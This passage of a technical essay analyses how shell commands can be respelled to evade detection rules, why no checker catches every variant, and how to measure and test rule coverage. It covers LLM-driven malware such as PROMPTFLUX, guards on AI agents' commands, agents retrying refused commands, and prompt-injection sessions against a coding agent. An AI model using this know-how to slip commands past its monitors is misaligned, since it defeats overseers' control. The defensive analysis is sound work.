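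Each substitute adds its own product of choices to the total, and so does each combination of programs. For example, `sort -r names.txt | uniq` passes the sorted lines to `uniq`, which removes adjacent duplicates, so the output is again the same. Under the rules above, this command has 2 orders, 7 forms of the option and 17 characters that can be escaped, for a total of 2 × 7 × 2¹⁷ = 1,835,008 spellings. A rule that matched all 2,441,216 spellings of the original command by requiring some form of `-u` would miss all of these.

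Intruders also have a practical reason to use programs already on the machine. As Outrata and colleagues explain, defenders can recognise known malware by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the program file. They can't treat a preinstalled program's hash as a sign of an attack, because the program also does everyday work, so matching the command line is one of the few methods left. The substitutes that a rule's author most needs to find are therefore often ordinary tools, and a broad rule against such a tool would flag much legitimate work.

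### People, tools and language models

Most variety in ordinary use probably comes from habit. One administrator types `-ru`, another types `-r -u`, and a third writes `--reverse --unique` in a script so that colleagues can read it. Some people also define their own commands. San Diego State University's *Aliases* mentions aliases that set default options for a command or correct a misspelling, so the same text may work for one user and fail for another. A backslash can also have an ordinary use, since typing `\sort` quickly bypasses an alias, but hardly anyone would put one in the middle of a word. A small number of spellings is likely to account for nearly everything people type.

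Obfuscation tools automatically rewrite a command so that it looks different but does the same thing, producing forms that people don't write themselves. Outrata and colleagues at the technology company Cisco could obtain only about 1,500 unique obfuscated commands from real attacks. They estimated that there might be as few as one obfuscated command per hundreds of thousands of log records. To train a detector, they used two open-source tools to generate 52,500 more. Someone with such a tool can produce another thousand variants with almost no effort, while a rule author who studies only the organisation's own logs may never see an obfuscated command.

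Language models are a newer source of variants because a coding agent's model normally writes each command afresh. It builds the text in small pieces and usually picks each one at random, with likelier pieces picked more often. The same request can therefore produce `sort -ru names.txt` in one session and `sort -r names.txt | uniq` in the next. Common forms are the most likely, so a model's commands tend to resemble what people type unless someone asks for an unusual form. But a model can easily switch programs between runs, unlike a person with fixed habits.

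### Malware that asks a model for its commands

Attackers have started to use models in this way too. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that within the previous year, attackers had gone from using AI to work faster to deploying AI-enabled malware in active operations. One example is PROMPTSTEAL. According to Dataconomy's *Google reveals AI powered malware using LLMs in real time* (2025), this program uses a language model to generate Windows commands that collect information about the computer. It reaches the model through Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ThaiCERT's *Google Warns* (2025) identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model that anyone can download.

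In *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, Larsen, a member of the Google team, links PROMPTSTEAL to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. He says PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware the team had observed using a model in this way in live operations. He calls another program, PROMPTFLUX, experimental. It contacted Google's Gemini model to try to modify itself and evade detection. The Google report called the technique "still nascent", in a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google*.

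Dataconomy reports that a third program, QUIETVAULT, steals credentials and uses AI command-line tools that it finds on the victim's machine. These tools matter for counting variants because one of them can replace many other programs. For example, asking a coding agent to "list the names backwards without repeats" could produce the same output as `sort -r -u names.txt`. The request has no fixed wording, but the agent may still run `sort` to carry it out, and a rule could match that command.

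In a follow-up report in February 2026, Google's analysts described another case, HONESTCUE, which requests program code from Gemini instead of shell commands. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, that code downloads more malware and runs it directly in memory. The analysts had not linked HONESTCUE to any particular campaign, and believed that one person or a small group was testing it. By the second quarter of 2026, *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) was describing a move from experimentation to industrial-scale use. It was describing attackers' use of models in general, so it doesn't show how common run-time commands have become.

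When a malicious program contains its commands, a YARA rule can search the file for them, and one signature can recognise every copy. This doesn't work for commands that a model supplies during the attack, because they aren't in the file. But the program still needs a request to send and a service to contact, and a signature can look for these unless the attacker hides them too. Logs of newly started programs can also record a generated command when it runs.

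A rule's author can learn less from a captured command, however, because the next run may produce a different one. Suppose a deny rule matches 95% of the commands that a model writes for some task, and an agent makes 20 independent attempts. The chance that the rule blocks all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In monitoring, repetition helps the defender instead. If a rule matched only 20% of the commands, the chance of at least one alert in 20 independent attempts would still be 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model that has produced an unmatched form once may well produce it again. Extra attempts would then add fewer alerts than this calculation suggests.

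## What no rule set can guarantee

A command may have infinitely many variants, and three limits can keep more rules or a cleverer checker from catching them all. A list or a regex can't describe every set of commands. No program can work out the effect of every possible script from its text. Where a program could work out the effect, it may take far too long. People often treat these limits as one, but they rest on different assumptions and have different remedies.

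### Lists, regular expressions and nesting

A finite list of exact strings has a longest entry. If infinitely many commands have the same effect, some are longer than that entry, so the list misses them.

A regex built from the basic operations can match infinitely many variants, such as those that differ only in their number of spaces, but it can only describe a regular language, which is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton's only memory is its current state, so it can't count without limit, as it would need to do to match brackets nested to any depth.

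Bash commands can contain nested brackets. In `echo $(echo $(echo hello))`, the shell runs the innermost command first and passes its output outwards, so the line prints "hello". Suppose a rule should match an `echo` with one `$(...)` substitution and nothing after it. The regex `^echo \$\([^()]*\)$` works for a single level, because `[^()]*` matches any run of characters other than brackets. Replacing that part with `.*` would allow deeper nesting, but the rule would then also match `echo $(echo hello); echo $(date)`, which contains a second command. To tell the two cases apart, a rule has to pair each closing bracket with its opening bracket.

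No finite automaton can recognize correct nesting at every depth. Suppose an automaton with *m* states accepted exactly the correctly nested texts. There are *m* + 1 texts that consist of between 1 and *m* + 1 opening brackets. That is more texts than states, so two different ones, with *i* and *j* brackets, must lead to the same state. The automaton has to accept *i* opening brackets followed by *i* closing ones. But it is in the same state after *j* opening brackets, so it also accepts *j* opening brackets followed by *i* closing ones, which is not correctly nested. The same argument works with `echo $(` in place of each opening bracket.

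This limit is easy to get around. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that correctly nested brackets form a context-free language, and that a program can always decide whether a text belongs to such a language. A parser does this by keeping a list of open brackets. A rule author who has only regexes can set a maximum depth and refuse anything deeper, since an automaton can count up to any fixed number.

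Rules about the form of a text can be perfect. Amer and colleagues note that, for any regular set of banned phrases, an automaton can check a text without error in as many steps as the text has characters. "The text contains `cat notes.txt`" is a rule of this kind. This guarantee does not extend to rules about what a command will do.

### Why no checker can predict every effect

A perfect checker for the effect "the contents of `notes.txt` appear on the screen" would, for any script, always finish and correctly report whether the script has this effect. It would also have complete information about the state of the machine.

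Now take any program that only performs a calculation, save it as `p.py`, and put it in this script:

```
python3 p.py > /dev/null
cat notes.txt
```

The first line runs the program and discards its output. If the program halts, the shell runs the second line, which displays the file. If the program runs forever, the shell never reaches the second line. The script therefore has the effect exactly when the program halts, so the perfect checker could determine whether each such program halts.

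In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this. If one existed, someone could write a program G that reads a program's text and uses the procedure to check whether that program halts when given its own text. If the result is "halts", G loops forever; otherwise G stops. When G is given its own text, it therefore halts exactly when the procedure's result is "doesn't halt". The procedure is wrong about G, so it can't exist, and neither can the perfect checker.

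Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no procedure always finishes with the right answer. Turning one problem into another, as the two-line script does, is called a reduction.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an ordinary-looking example of such a program. It searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture is unproved. When `p.py` runs this search, the script displays `notes.txt` only if the conjecture is false. A simple pattern rule will find the undisguised `cat notes.txt` on the script's second line, but if the conjecture is true, that match is a false alarm.

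If a script displays the file, running it for long enough will confirm this. But if a script never displays the file, running it can't always confirm that, because the next step might display it. Pérez-Acle proves that a set of rules backed by checkable evidence can cover all programs that perform a forbidden action, but not all programs that never do. If the requirement is that a program's output must not depend on a secret, no such set can cover either all programs that meet it or all programs that violate it. One run may publish something while the other stays silent, and an observer can't always tell whether the silent run has stopped or is just slow.

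Adding rules doesn't remove the gap. For any set of rules that certifies only safe programs, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the set leaves out. The program searches for evidence that the rules certify it, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds some. If the search succeeded, the rules would have certified an unsafe program, which they never do. So the search always fails, and the program is safe but uncertified. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rules.

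### Rice's theorem and Cohen's viruses

Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, so that programs with the same behaviour either all have it or all lack it. Such a property is undecidable unless every program has it or none does. The theorem covers "deletes a file" and "does the same as `sort -r -u names.txt`". It does not cover "contains the word `cat`", because two programs can behave identically but have different text. It also does not cover "deletes a file within a thousand steps", which a checker can decide by running the program for a thousand steps.

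Rice's theorem concerns the results that programs return. Amer and colleagues restate it for actions, since a program can do damage without returning a result. They also show that if a property is undecidable, any checker that has to handle every possible text must be wrong about infinitely many of them. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect. A rule author who fixes misses and false alarms one at a time will therefore never finish.

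Fred Cohen applied this kind of reasoning to malware in the 1980s. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) supposed that a procedure could tell from a program's text whether it was a virus, and then described a program that runs the procedure on its own text. If the result is "virus", the program infects nothing, and if the result is "not a virus", it infects other programs, so the procedure is wrong in both cases. Cohen (1987) presented the theory, together with experiments, in the journal article *Computer Viruses*.

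The 1984 text also contains an argument that no checker can correctly judge the equivalence of every pair of virus variants. Two versions of a virus could each run the checker on the pair. If the result is "equivalent", one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If the result is "different", neither prints anything, so they behave identically. Both versions are still viruses, whatever they print. Similarly, `cat notes.txt` and `cat -n notes.txt` are equivalent for disclosure but not for exact output.

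### Finite machines and the cost of being right

These proofs assume unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (Bueno, Compton and colleagues, 2013) criticises malware research for relying on that assumption. The paper considers unpacking, in which a program decompresses or decrypts hidden instructions and then runs them. In the researchers' model, detecting this behaviour is undecidable in general but becomes decidable if the program's memory is limited. If its running time is limited too, the problem is NP-complete, which means a correct method exists but may be very slow.

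Limited memory helps because a program with *m* bits of memory, including its position in the code, can be in at most 2ᵐ states. If it gets no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so a checker can stop after 2ᵐ steps. With eight bytes of memory, or 64 bits, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps, which would take about 585 years at a billion steps per second.

Pérez-Acle considers whether a program performs a forbidden action within *T* steps. A checker might sometimes answer this without running the program step by step, but it can't always do so and still be correct. For any supposedly always-correct checker, one can write a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finished early, the program would have time to prove it wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore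 spend roughly *T* steps on that program, about as long as running it in a sandbox. A checker that is faster on every program must make mistakes or leave some programs undecided.

Satisfiability is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Given a formula that combines true-or-false variables, the problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes the formula true. Checking one choice is quick, but *N* variables have 2ᴺ possible choices, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

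In 2003, Spinellis used satisfiability to study mutating viruses of bounded length. He assumed that the defender already knows the virus and the system it runs on, which is much closer to a real virus scanner's situation than Cohen's general question is. He also assumed that the detector must be right about every candidate.

Each copy of Spinellis's imaginary virus carries a formula, a counter and a flag. The binary digits of the counter give the values of the variables. When the virus makes a new copy, it tests the formula with these values, switches the flag on if the formula is true, and adds one to the counter. Once on, the flag stays on. For the formula "(*x*₀ or *x*₁) and not *x*₀", this happens:

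| Counter | *x*₀ | *x*₁ | Formula | Flag in the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | off |
| 1 | true | false | false | off |
| 2 | false | true | true | on |
| 3 | true | true | false | on |

Suppose a scanner finds a copy with the counter at 4 and the flag on. It can descend from the original only if some choice of values makes the formula true. A detector that quickly recognised descendants, and nothing else, would therefore solve satisfiability quickly. Spinellis states the result as NP-completeness; the construction shows that reliable detection is at least as hard as satisfiability.

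He also describes a detector that avoids this problem by flagging every copy that contains this replication code, whatever its counter and flag. Its running time would grow only in proportion to the length of the text. It would wrongly flag copies that the virus could never have produced, but such copies would hardly ever appear, and users would probably accept the occasional false alarm.

*On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2007) is about how many forms attack code can take. Shellcode is machine code that an attacker injects into a running program, not shell commands. Attackers often encode most of it and put a short decoder in front, which must run without being decoded first. The researchers examined 10,000 samples from each of six existing tools for disguising shellcode. Some tools left the same bytes in the same places in every decoder,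 so a signature could recognise their output. But the bytes differed between tools, so a signature for one wouldn't work for another.

The researchers then looked for ten-byte strings that act as code and modify nearby memory, as decoders do. There are 2⁸⁰ strings of that length, too many to test them all, so they used a search that repeatedly altered and recombined successful strings. After several weeks it had found about two million, widely scattered, and the rate of new finds had not slowed. They concluded that covering 30-byte decoders would require on the order of 2²⁴⁰ signatures.

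That last figure is an extrapolation. It is the number of all possible 30-byte strings, whether or not they decode anything, with one signature for each. The search covered shorter strings and tested for a looser property than being a working decoder. Its two million results are good evidence against trying to list decoders individually, but weaker evidence against using patterns that each match many decoders, or a rule that tolerates false alarms.

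### What the theorems leave possible

*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) states in its abstract that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". The undecidability results rule out a checker that accepts any program, works from the text alone, and always reaches a verdict, with no false positives or false negatives. A tool that gives up one of these requirements can still offer a guarantee.

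A checker that over-approximates refuses every command it can't show to be harmless. It therefore refuses all the harmful variants, but also some harmless commands. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks shell commands from AI agents, uses this approach in one part of its design. It denies a command by default if it can't parse the command and the text contains a high-risk word.

Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable effect, a checker that never allows a harmful command must refuse infinitely many harmless ones. Those refusals can still be rare in practice. Suppose a rule author examines a finite set of commands that accounts for more than 99% of all requests, allows the harmless ones and refuses everything else. The checker then blocks every harmful command, however it is worded, and wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of requests. Amer and colleagues show that a suitable finite set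 exists for any pattern of use and any percentage below 100. The guarantee depends on the rule author judging each allowed command correctly and on the machine staying in the state the rule author assumed.

Pérez-Acle reaches a similar conclusion by separating the programs a gatekeeper must allow from those it may allow. The gatekeeper needs a checkable set that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The set can include or leave out any other harmless program.

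Another option is to restrict the language. For example, a command language could allow only `cat`, `head` and `sort`, with a few fixed options and filenames written out in full, and no variables, substitutions or scripts. A checker could then tell from the text which file each command will display. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) notes that such restrictions can make checking decidable but reduce what an agent can express. The restriction must limit what programs can compute. Requiring every script to be in Python with a standard layout would not help, because Python can express any computation. An allowed program with an option that runs other programs causes the same problem, so the language has to restrict options too.

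Similarly, a more expressive rule language can be harder to analyze. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) considers AI agent policies that can use two unlimited counters. No tool can determine for every such policy whether it can ever trigger, so rule authors can't rely on an automatic check to find all the rules that never fire. This check is possible for regexes built from the basic operations, because a program can check whether any path through the regex's automaton leads to an accepting state.

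The third option is to act while the program runs. A monitor can handle the script with the Goldbach search without resolving the conjecture, by letting the search run and stepping in only if `cat` tries to open `notes.txt`. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on a specified set of actions exactly if it observes every action and can stop each one in time. How well real sandboxes meet these conditions is a practical matter.

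*The Two Boundaries* extends Rice's theorem to monitors, arguing that none can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy. This limit applies to a monitor that has to predict the action. A monitor that receives the request before the system carries it out only needs to compare the request with the banned ones. The limit also applies when the harm lies in content. If a program writes a new script to a file, a monitor can't always determine what that script would do. It can allow the file and control the script's actions later, as long as the script also runs under the monitor.

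### Whether attackers use so many variants

Someone who maintains rules might object that real attackers mostly reuse a few familiar commands and don't write programs about Goldbach's conjecture, and some evidence supports this. In simulations of 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficult cases come from programs designed to defeat a checker, not from typical ones. Random programs aren't a sample of attacks, but the scarcity of obfuscated commands in the Cisco researchers' data also supports the objection.

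The objection is compatible with the theorems, which show that any checker of a certain kind will be wrong about some commands, but not how often anyone will submit those commands. If the harmful commands submitted in practice take only a few forms, a short set of rules can catch nearly all of them. Whether they do has to be measured, and the answer can differ between an agent's accidental deletions, widely shared attack tools and an intruder who has studied the rules.

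Attacks can also change once the rules are in use. Cohen imagined a virus whose first line was always 1234567 and a defence that refused to run any program beginning with that line. The defence works until an attacker who knows about it changes the line to 123456. Measured only on past attacks, which all used the same variant, it would have had a perfect detection rate.

Amer and colleagues give a lower limit on the expected loss in such cases. If α is the share of requests that come from an adversary, σ is the chance that the adversary gets a harmful request through, and λ is the least damage it then causes, the expected loss per request is at least α × σ × λ. For example, if one request in 10,000 comes from an adversary who succeeds half the time and causes at least $20,000 of damage, the expected loss is at least $1 per request, even if the rules handle everyone else's commands correctly.

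## Measuring coverage

A coverage figure depends on the choice of variants and the weight given to each. The same ten rules can score 100%, 97%, 3% or 0% on the same effect, and all four figures can be correct. Anyone reading or reporting a coverage figure therefore needs to know which measure produced it.

### Three measures

As before, *V* is the set of variants of an effect, and *M* is the set of commands that the rules match.

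The simplest measure is a share. Because *V* may be infinite, the tester chooses a limit *n* on the length or cost of a variant, where cost could be the number of changes to the command's usual form. If *V*ₙ is the set of variants within that limit, the bounded share is

*C*ₙ = (number of variants in both *M* and *V*ₙ) / (number of variants in *V*ₙ).

The second measure, expected coverage *C*ₚ, is the probability that the rules match the next command with this effect. Let *P*(*v*) be the probability that this command is variant *v*. Then *C*ₚ is the sum of *P*(*v*) over all variants that the rules match.

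The third is the worst case, which is 1 if *M* contains all of *V* and 0 if any variant is missing.

The command `sort -r -u names.txt` shows how far the measures can differ. It has 298 argument lists under the assumptions used earlier. Suppose a rule set has ten exact rules on the argument list, one for each way to write the command with short options only. Six of these have separate options in different orders, and four have bundled options such as `-ru`. With single spaces, the ten commands are 18 or 20 characters long. The longest of the 298 are 33 characters long and contain both `--reverse` and `--unique`.

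| Length limit | Variants within the limit | Variants matched | Bounded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 characters | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 21 characters | 16 | 10 | 62.5% |
| 25 characters | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 33 characters | 298 | 10 | 3.4% |

Suppose 97% of the commands with this effect in a company's logs use only short options. If usage stays the same, the expected coverage is 97%. The rule set still fails in the worst case, because `sort -r --unique names.txt` matches none of the ten rules.

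Expected coverage depends on the source of the commands. If a program picked one of the 298 argument lists at random, the rules would match its choice 3.4% of the time. Someone who had read the rules and wanted to avoid them would always choose an unmatched variant, so coverage would be 0%. The worst case is the lowest value of *C*ₚ over all distributions *P*. It is 0% if even one variant is unmatched, because some distribution puts all its weight on that variant.

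For accidents caused by a coding agent, the right distribution is the commands that agent writes. For an intruder who can read the rules, only the worst case offers any assurance, and the previous section showed that a pattern rule can rarely meet that standard. The bounded share requires no usage data, so it is useful for comparing two drafts of a rule, but it gives spellings that nobody types the same weight as common ones.

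### How small gaps multiply

A rule can accept most forms of every part of a command and still miss most commands. Suppose each variant results from *d* choices, such as the form of an option or the position of a filename. Choice *i* has *m*ᵢ options, and the rule accepts *a*ᵢ of them. If no choice restricts another, there are *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*_d variants. The rule matches a variant only if it accepts the option taken at every choice, so it matches *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*_d of them. Dividing the second number by the first gives

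*C* = (*a*₁/*m*₁) × (*a*₂/*m*₂) × … × (*a*_d/*m*_d).

A rule that accepts nine options out of ten at each of ten choices has a coverage of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A reviewer who varied one choice at a time would see ten results of 90% and might expect a similar figure overall. To reach 90% for the whole command, the rule would have to accept about 99% of the options at each choice.

The formula treats all options as equally likely. If they aren't, *p*ᵢ replaces the fraction *a*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the option picked for choice *i* is accepted. The product is still correct as long as the choices are independent. Probabilities are also needed when a choice has unlimited options, such as the number of spaces between two words, because *a*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ is undefined when *m*ᵢ is infinite.

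Choices in real commands are often correlated. For example, people who write one option name in full tend to write the next one in full as well. Suppose again that each of ten choices falls on an accepted option 90% of the time. If the unaccepted options always occur together, the rule misses only 10% of commands. If they never occur together, every command contains exactly one unaccepted option and the rule misses everything. The ten individual figures are therefore consistent with any coverage between 0% and 90%.

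Choices can also exclude one another. For the ten exact `sort` rules, the formula gives 6/6 × 1/7 × 1/7, or 2.0%, because the rules accept every order but only one of the seven forms of each option. The true share is 3.4%, because the formula omits the four bundled spellings, where the form of each option can't be chosen separately.

The formula also assumes that one unaccepted option is enough to cause a miss, but with several rules, another rule may still match. If two rules depend on different, independent choices and each matches half of the variants, together they miss only a quarter, because both must fail for a variant to go undetected.

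When different programs can produce the same effect, the tester calculates coverage for each program and weights it by the share of arriving commands that use it. For example, a rule set might match 95% of the spellings that use `sort` but none that use another program. If 40% of arriving commands use another program, overall coverage is 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%. Matching more `sort` spellings could add at most three percentage points.

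### Repeated attempts

An agent whose command is refused may try another to finish its task, and an intruder may repeat an action on many machines. The earlier calculation for 20 attempts extends to any number *k*. Let *C* be the coverage for a single attempt, and assume again that the attempts are independent. A blocking rule stops all *k* attempts with probability *C*ᵏ, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − *C*ᵏ. A monitoring rule misses all *k* attempts with probability (1 − *C*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − (1 − *C*)ᵏ.

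| Attempts | At least one passes a blocking rule with *C* = 0.95 | At least one sets off an alarm with *C* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% |
| 20 | 64% | 99.9% |

The blocking rule looks far better at the first attempt and far worse at the twentieth, because prevention has to match every attempt while detection has to match only one. Over five attempts, a rule set with *C* = 0.5 has a 97% chance of raising at least one alarm if it monitors, and the same chance of letting at least one command through if it blocks.

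Higher coverage delays the failure of a blocking rule but doesn't prevent it. At 95% coverage, the chance that at least one malicious command gets through exceeds 50% after 14 attempts. At 99% coverage this takes 69 attempts, and at 99.9% it takes 693. An agent that runs unattended for days could make that many attempts.

A limit on refusals caps the chance that a command gets through, however persistent the agent is. If the software ends the session and calls a person after the third refusal, the chance that a command passes first is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. This works because each refusal also serves as an alarm. With monitoring, if *C* = 0.3, the first alarm comes on average at attempt 3.3, and ending the session then can't undo the earlier commands, which have already taken effect.

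Real attempts often resemble one another. In the extreme case, a script submits the same text every time, so after twenty attempts the chance of a pass is still 5% and the chance of an alarm is still 30%. An attacker who learns from refusals can do better than the figures in the table, because each refusal shows which wording to avoid next.

Harmless commands also repeat, and far more often than malicious ones. In the company network that Uetz and colleagues studied, more than 50,000 users generated about 155 million records of newly started programs in four weeks. A rule that wrongly flagged one record in a million would have produced about 155 false alarms in that time, and several hundred such rules could have produced tens of thousands.

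### Running a test

A coverage test begins with an effect that a program can check. For the `sort` command, the effect could be "prints the distinct lines of `names.txt` in reverse order and nothing else". The lines in the test file must distinguish this effect from similar ones. With the lines "pear", "apple" and "pear", the right output is "pear" followed by "apple", and plain `sort -r` fails because it prints "pear" twice. Without a repeated line, `sort -r` would wrongly pass as a variant.

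The tester then generates candidates one class at a time, because a list written from memory tends to contain many examples of one class and none of another. The classes are the five kinds of respelling from the earlier count, substitutes, and values that exist only at run time.

The tester has to run each candidate in a disposable container or virtual machine before counting it, because some won't have the intended effect, and a rule that doesn't match those hasn't missed anything. Uetz and colleagues did this by hand. For each rule, they read the reports it cited, carried out the malicious action on a Windows 10 machine, and confirmed in the event log that the rule matched. They then looked for command lines that did exactly the same thing without matching the rule, and checked that no other Sigma rule matched the altered version. For every rule they could evade, they recorded at least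 three matching and three unmatched events, which gave 461 matches alongside the 512 misses.

Attacks on AI agents need the same check, because an agent may ignore a malicious instruction. For *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 sessions of a coding agent, many of them with a planted attack. They counted a session as malicious only if the records showed that the attack had taken effect, and 1,358 sessions qualified. In another 1,002, the agent never used the tool that contained the attack. In 396 more, it used the tool but the records didn't confirm the effect, and the researchers left these out of the scoring. Under a broader definition that also counted the unconfirmed and unused attacks as malicious, their trained detectors scored between 0.08 and 0.18 lower on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

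The test also has to include variants that the author did not use to write the rule. For example, an author who has seen short and long options might write the regex `^sort -(r|-reverse) -(u|-unique) names\.txt$`. The table shows the original command with one class of change applied at a time.

| Class of change | Variants, including the original where it belongs | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution of full long options for short ones | 4 | 4 |
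| Reordering of the three words after `sort` | 6 | 1 |
| Omission of letters from both long options | 25 | 0 |

Writing the rule from two of the four substitution variants and testing it on the other two would give a result of 100%. The gaps appear only when the tester holds out whole classes. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) makes a similar point about language models trained to recognise malicious PowerShell commands. Such a model can stay accurate on held-out examples from the same distribution as its training data, which developers usually use for testing, but fail on rewritten commands that behave identically.

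King and colleagues divided their attacks into seven families, trained each detector on six, and tested it on the seventh. One detector, a language model that read summaries of system calls, scored 0.922 on unseen families. To check whether it relied on details of the laboratory, they replaced most network addresses and temporary file paths with placeholders and retrained it, and the score fell to 0.759. Part of that drop comes from losing real information about the attacks, which the addresses and paths also carry. But test variants that share a directory name or a server address can make any rule look better than it is.

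A test can become circular in other ways. For some rules in *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026), the log entry that should trigger the rule contains the rule's own first keyword. The paper acknowledges that a pass therefore checks the test machinery and not whether the rule generalises. Vendors' tests on stored attacks are more demanding but still use examples available to the rule's author. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Splunk, a SIEM vendor, tests each rule on recordings of the attack it is meant to detect. All 30 Splunk rules in the paper's comparison passed. The paper's own program derived rules from public attack code without using the recordings, and those rules detected 28 of the same 30 attacks. The second score is lower but is better evidence of generalisation, because different people wrote the attack code used to derive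 the rules and the code used to make the recordings.

The test should also include harmless commands, because a rule that matches everything has perfect coverage on all three measures. King and colleagues adapted rules from a widely used rule engine for Linux servers to run on their recordings. At least one rule fired in every session, malicious or harmless, because the agent's normal activity was enough to trigger one.

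### Reporting an interval

If the tester draws variants at random and the rules match 19 of 20, the observed coverage is 95%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of 76% to 99%. If the rules match 380 of 400, the observed coverage is the same, but the interval narrows to between 92% and 97%. Even after 50 matches in 50 random trials, the true miss rate could still be almost 6%. After *n* random trials without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*.

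These intervals assume that each variant is an independent draw. A hundred variants of one command usually aren't, because a rule that misses one may miss similar variants for the same reason. To account for this, King and colleagues grouped attack sessions by attack design and harmless sessions by server. They drew whole groups at random 1,000 times and recalculated the score each time. The spread of those scores reflects the number of different attacks in the test as well as the number of sessions.

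A random sample supports an estimate only for the source it came from. When the tester takes equal numbers from each class, they should report the results separately by class or weight them by how often each class occurs. Otherwise the total mostly reflects how many examples of each class the tester chose to include.

### Testing combinations

A miss may occur only when two changes appear together. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten choices with two options each already give 1,024 commands. Combinatorial test design uses a smaller set in which every pair of options appears at least once. For three choices with two options each, four commands are enough instead of eight:

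| Command | Reverse option | Unique option | Filename |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sort -r -u names.txt` | short | short | last |
| `sort names.txt -r --unique` | short | long | first |
| `sort names.txt --reverse -u` | long | short | first |
| `sort --reverse --unique names.txt` | long | long | last |

For ten choices with two options each, six well-chosen commands cover every pair of options from different choices. In a table with a row for each command and a column for each choice, any two columns contain all four possible pairs. If a rule fails whenever two particular options occur together, at least one of the six commands will expose the failure.

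The tests can miss a failure that depends on three options. In the example, a rule that missed only `sort names.txt --reverse --unique` would pass all four tests. The tester can require every triple to appear, but this takes more commands. For three choices with two options each, it takes all eight possible commands.

The tester chose these commands to contain unusual pairs, so the share that a rule matches doesn't estimate its coverage of *V* or of what people type. A random sample can estimate the overall miss rate well but may contain no example of a rare pair. A thorough test uses the chosen commands to find gaps and a random sample to estimate how much those gaps matter.

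### Estimating what hasn't appeared yet

A sample of real commands can also show roughly how likely the next command is to have a form not yet seen. Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates this chance as *n*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of commands in the sample and *n*₁ is the number of forms that occur exactly once.

Suppose a tester gives a coding agent the `sort` task 50 times and gets the following results, which are invented for illustration:

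| Form | Times seen |
|---|---|
| `sort -ru names.txt` | 24 |
| `sort -r -u names.txt` | 14 |
| `sort -u names.txt \| sort -r` | 6 |
| `sort -r names.txt \| uniq` | 3 |
| three other forms | 1 each |

Here *n*₁ = 3, so the estimate is 3/50, or 6%. If we remove one of the 50 observations at random, the chance that its form doesn't occur among the other 49 is exactly 3/50, because three forms were seen only once. The next observation will be compared with 50 others instead of 49, so its chance of having a new form is about the same.

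A rule set that listed all seven forms would match every command in the sample, but its estimated chance of matching the next command is about 94%. A broader rule might also match some unseen forms, so this estimate applies only to an exact list.

The estimate can also help analysts decide when to stop collecting examples. If half the forms are still appearing for the first time, the log is far too small to base a list on. If no form occurs only once, the estimate is zero, though a few rare forms may remain.

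Good–Turing estimation gives the total probability of the unseen forms, not their number, so thousands of rare spellings could share that 6%. The estimate also assumes that future commands come from the same source as the sample. A new model version, a different prompt or newly installed software can change which forms appear and how often, and commands from an attacker evading the rules don't come from that source at all.

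### Counting techniques instead

Security teams often report a different kind of coverage, the percentage of ATT&CK techniques for which they have at least one rule. ATT&CK is a public catalogue from the non-profit MITRE that sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are aims, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. Sigma rules carry tags that refer to ATT&CK, so a team can use them to count the techniques its rules address.

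That percentage doesn't measure how many variants each rule matches. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran note that one entry in the catalogue is "Obfuscated Files or Information". A single rule against one disguise would make the whole entry count as covered. If a team had one rule for each of 50 techniques and each rule matched a fifth of the variants, it would report 100% technique coverage but have 20% variant coverage. The technique count also stays the same when someone adds an exclusion that narrows a rule, because the tag doesn't change. Rule authors rarely remove exclusions, so a variant test needs repeating after a rule changes.

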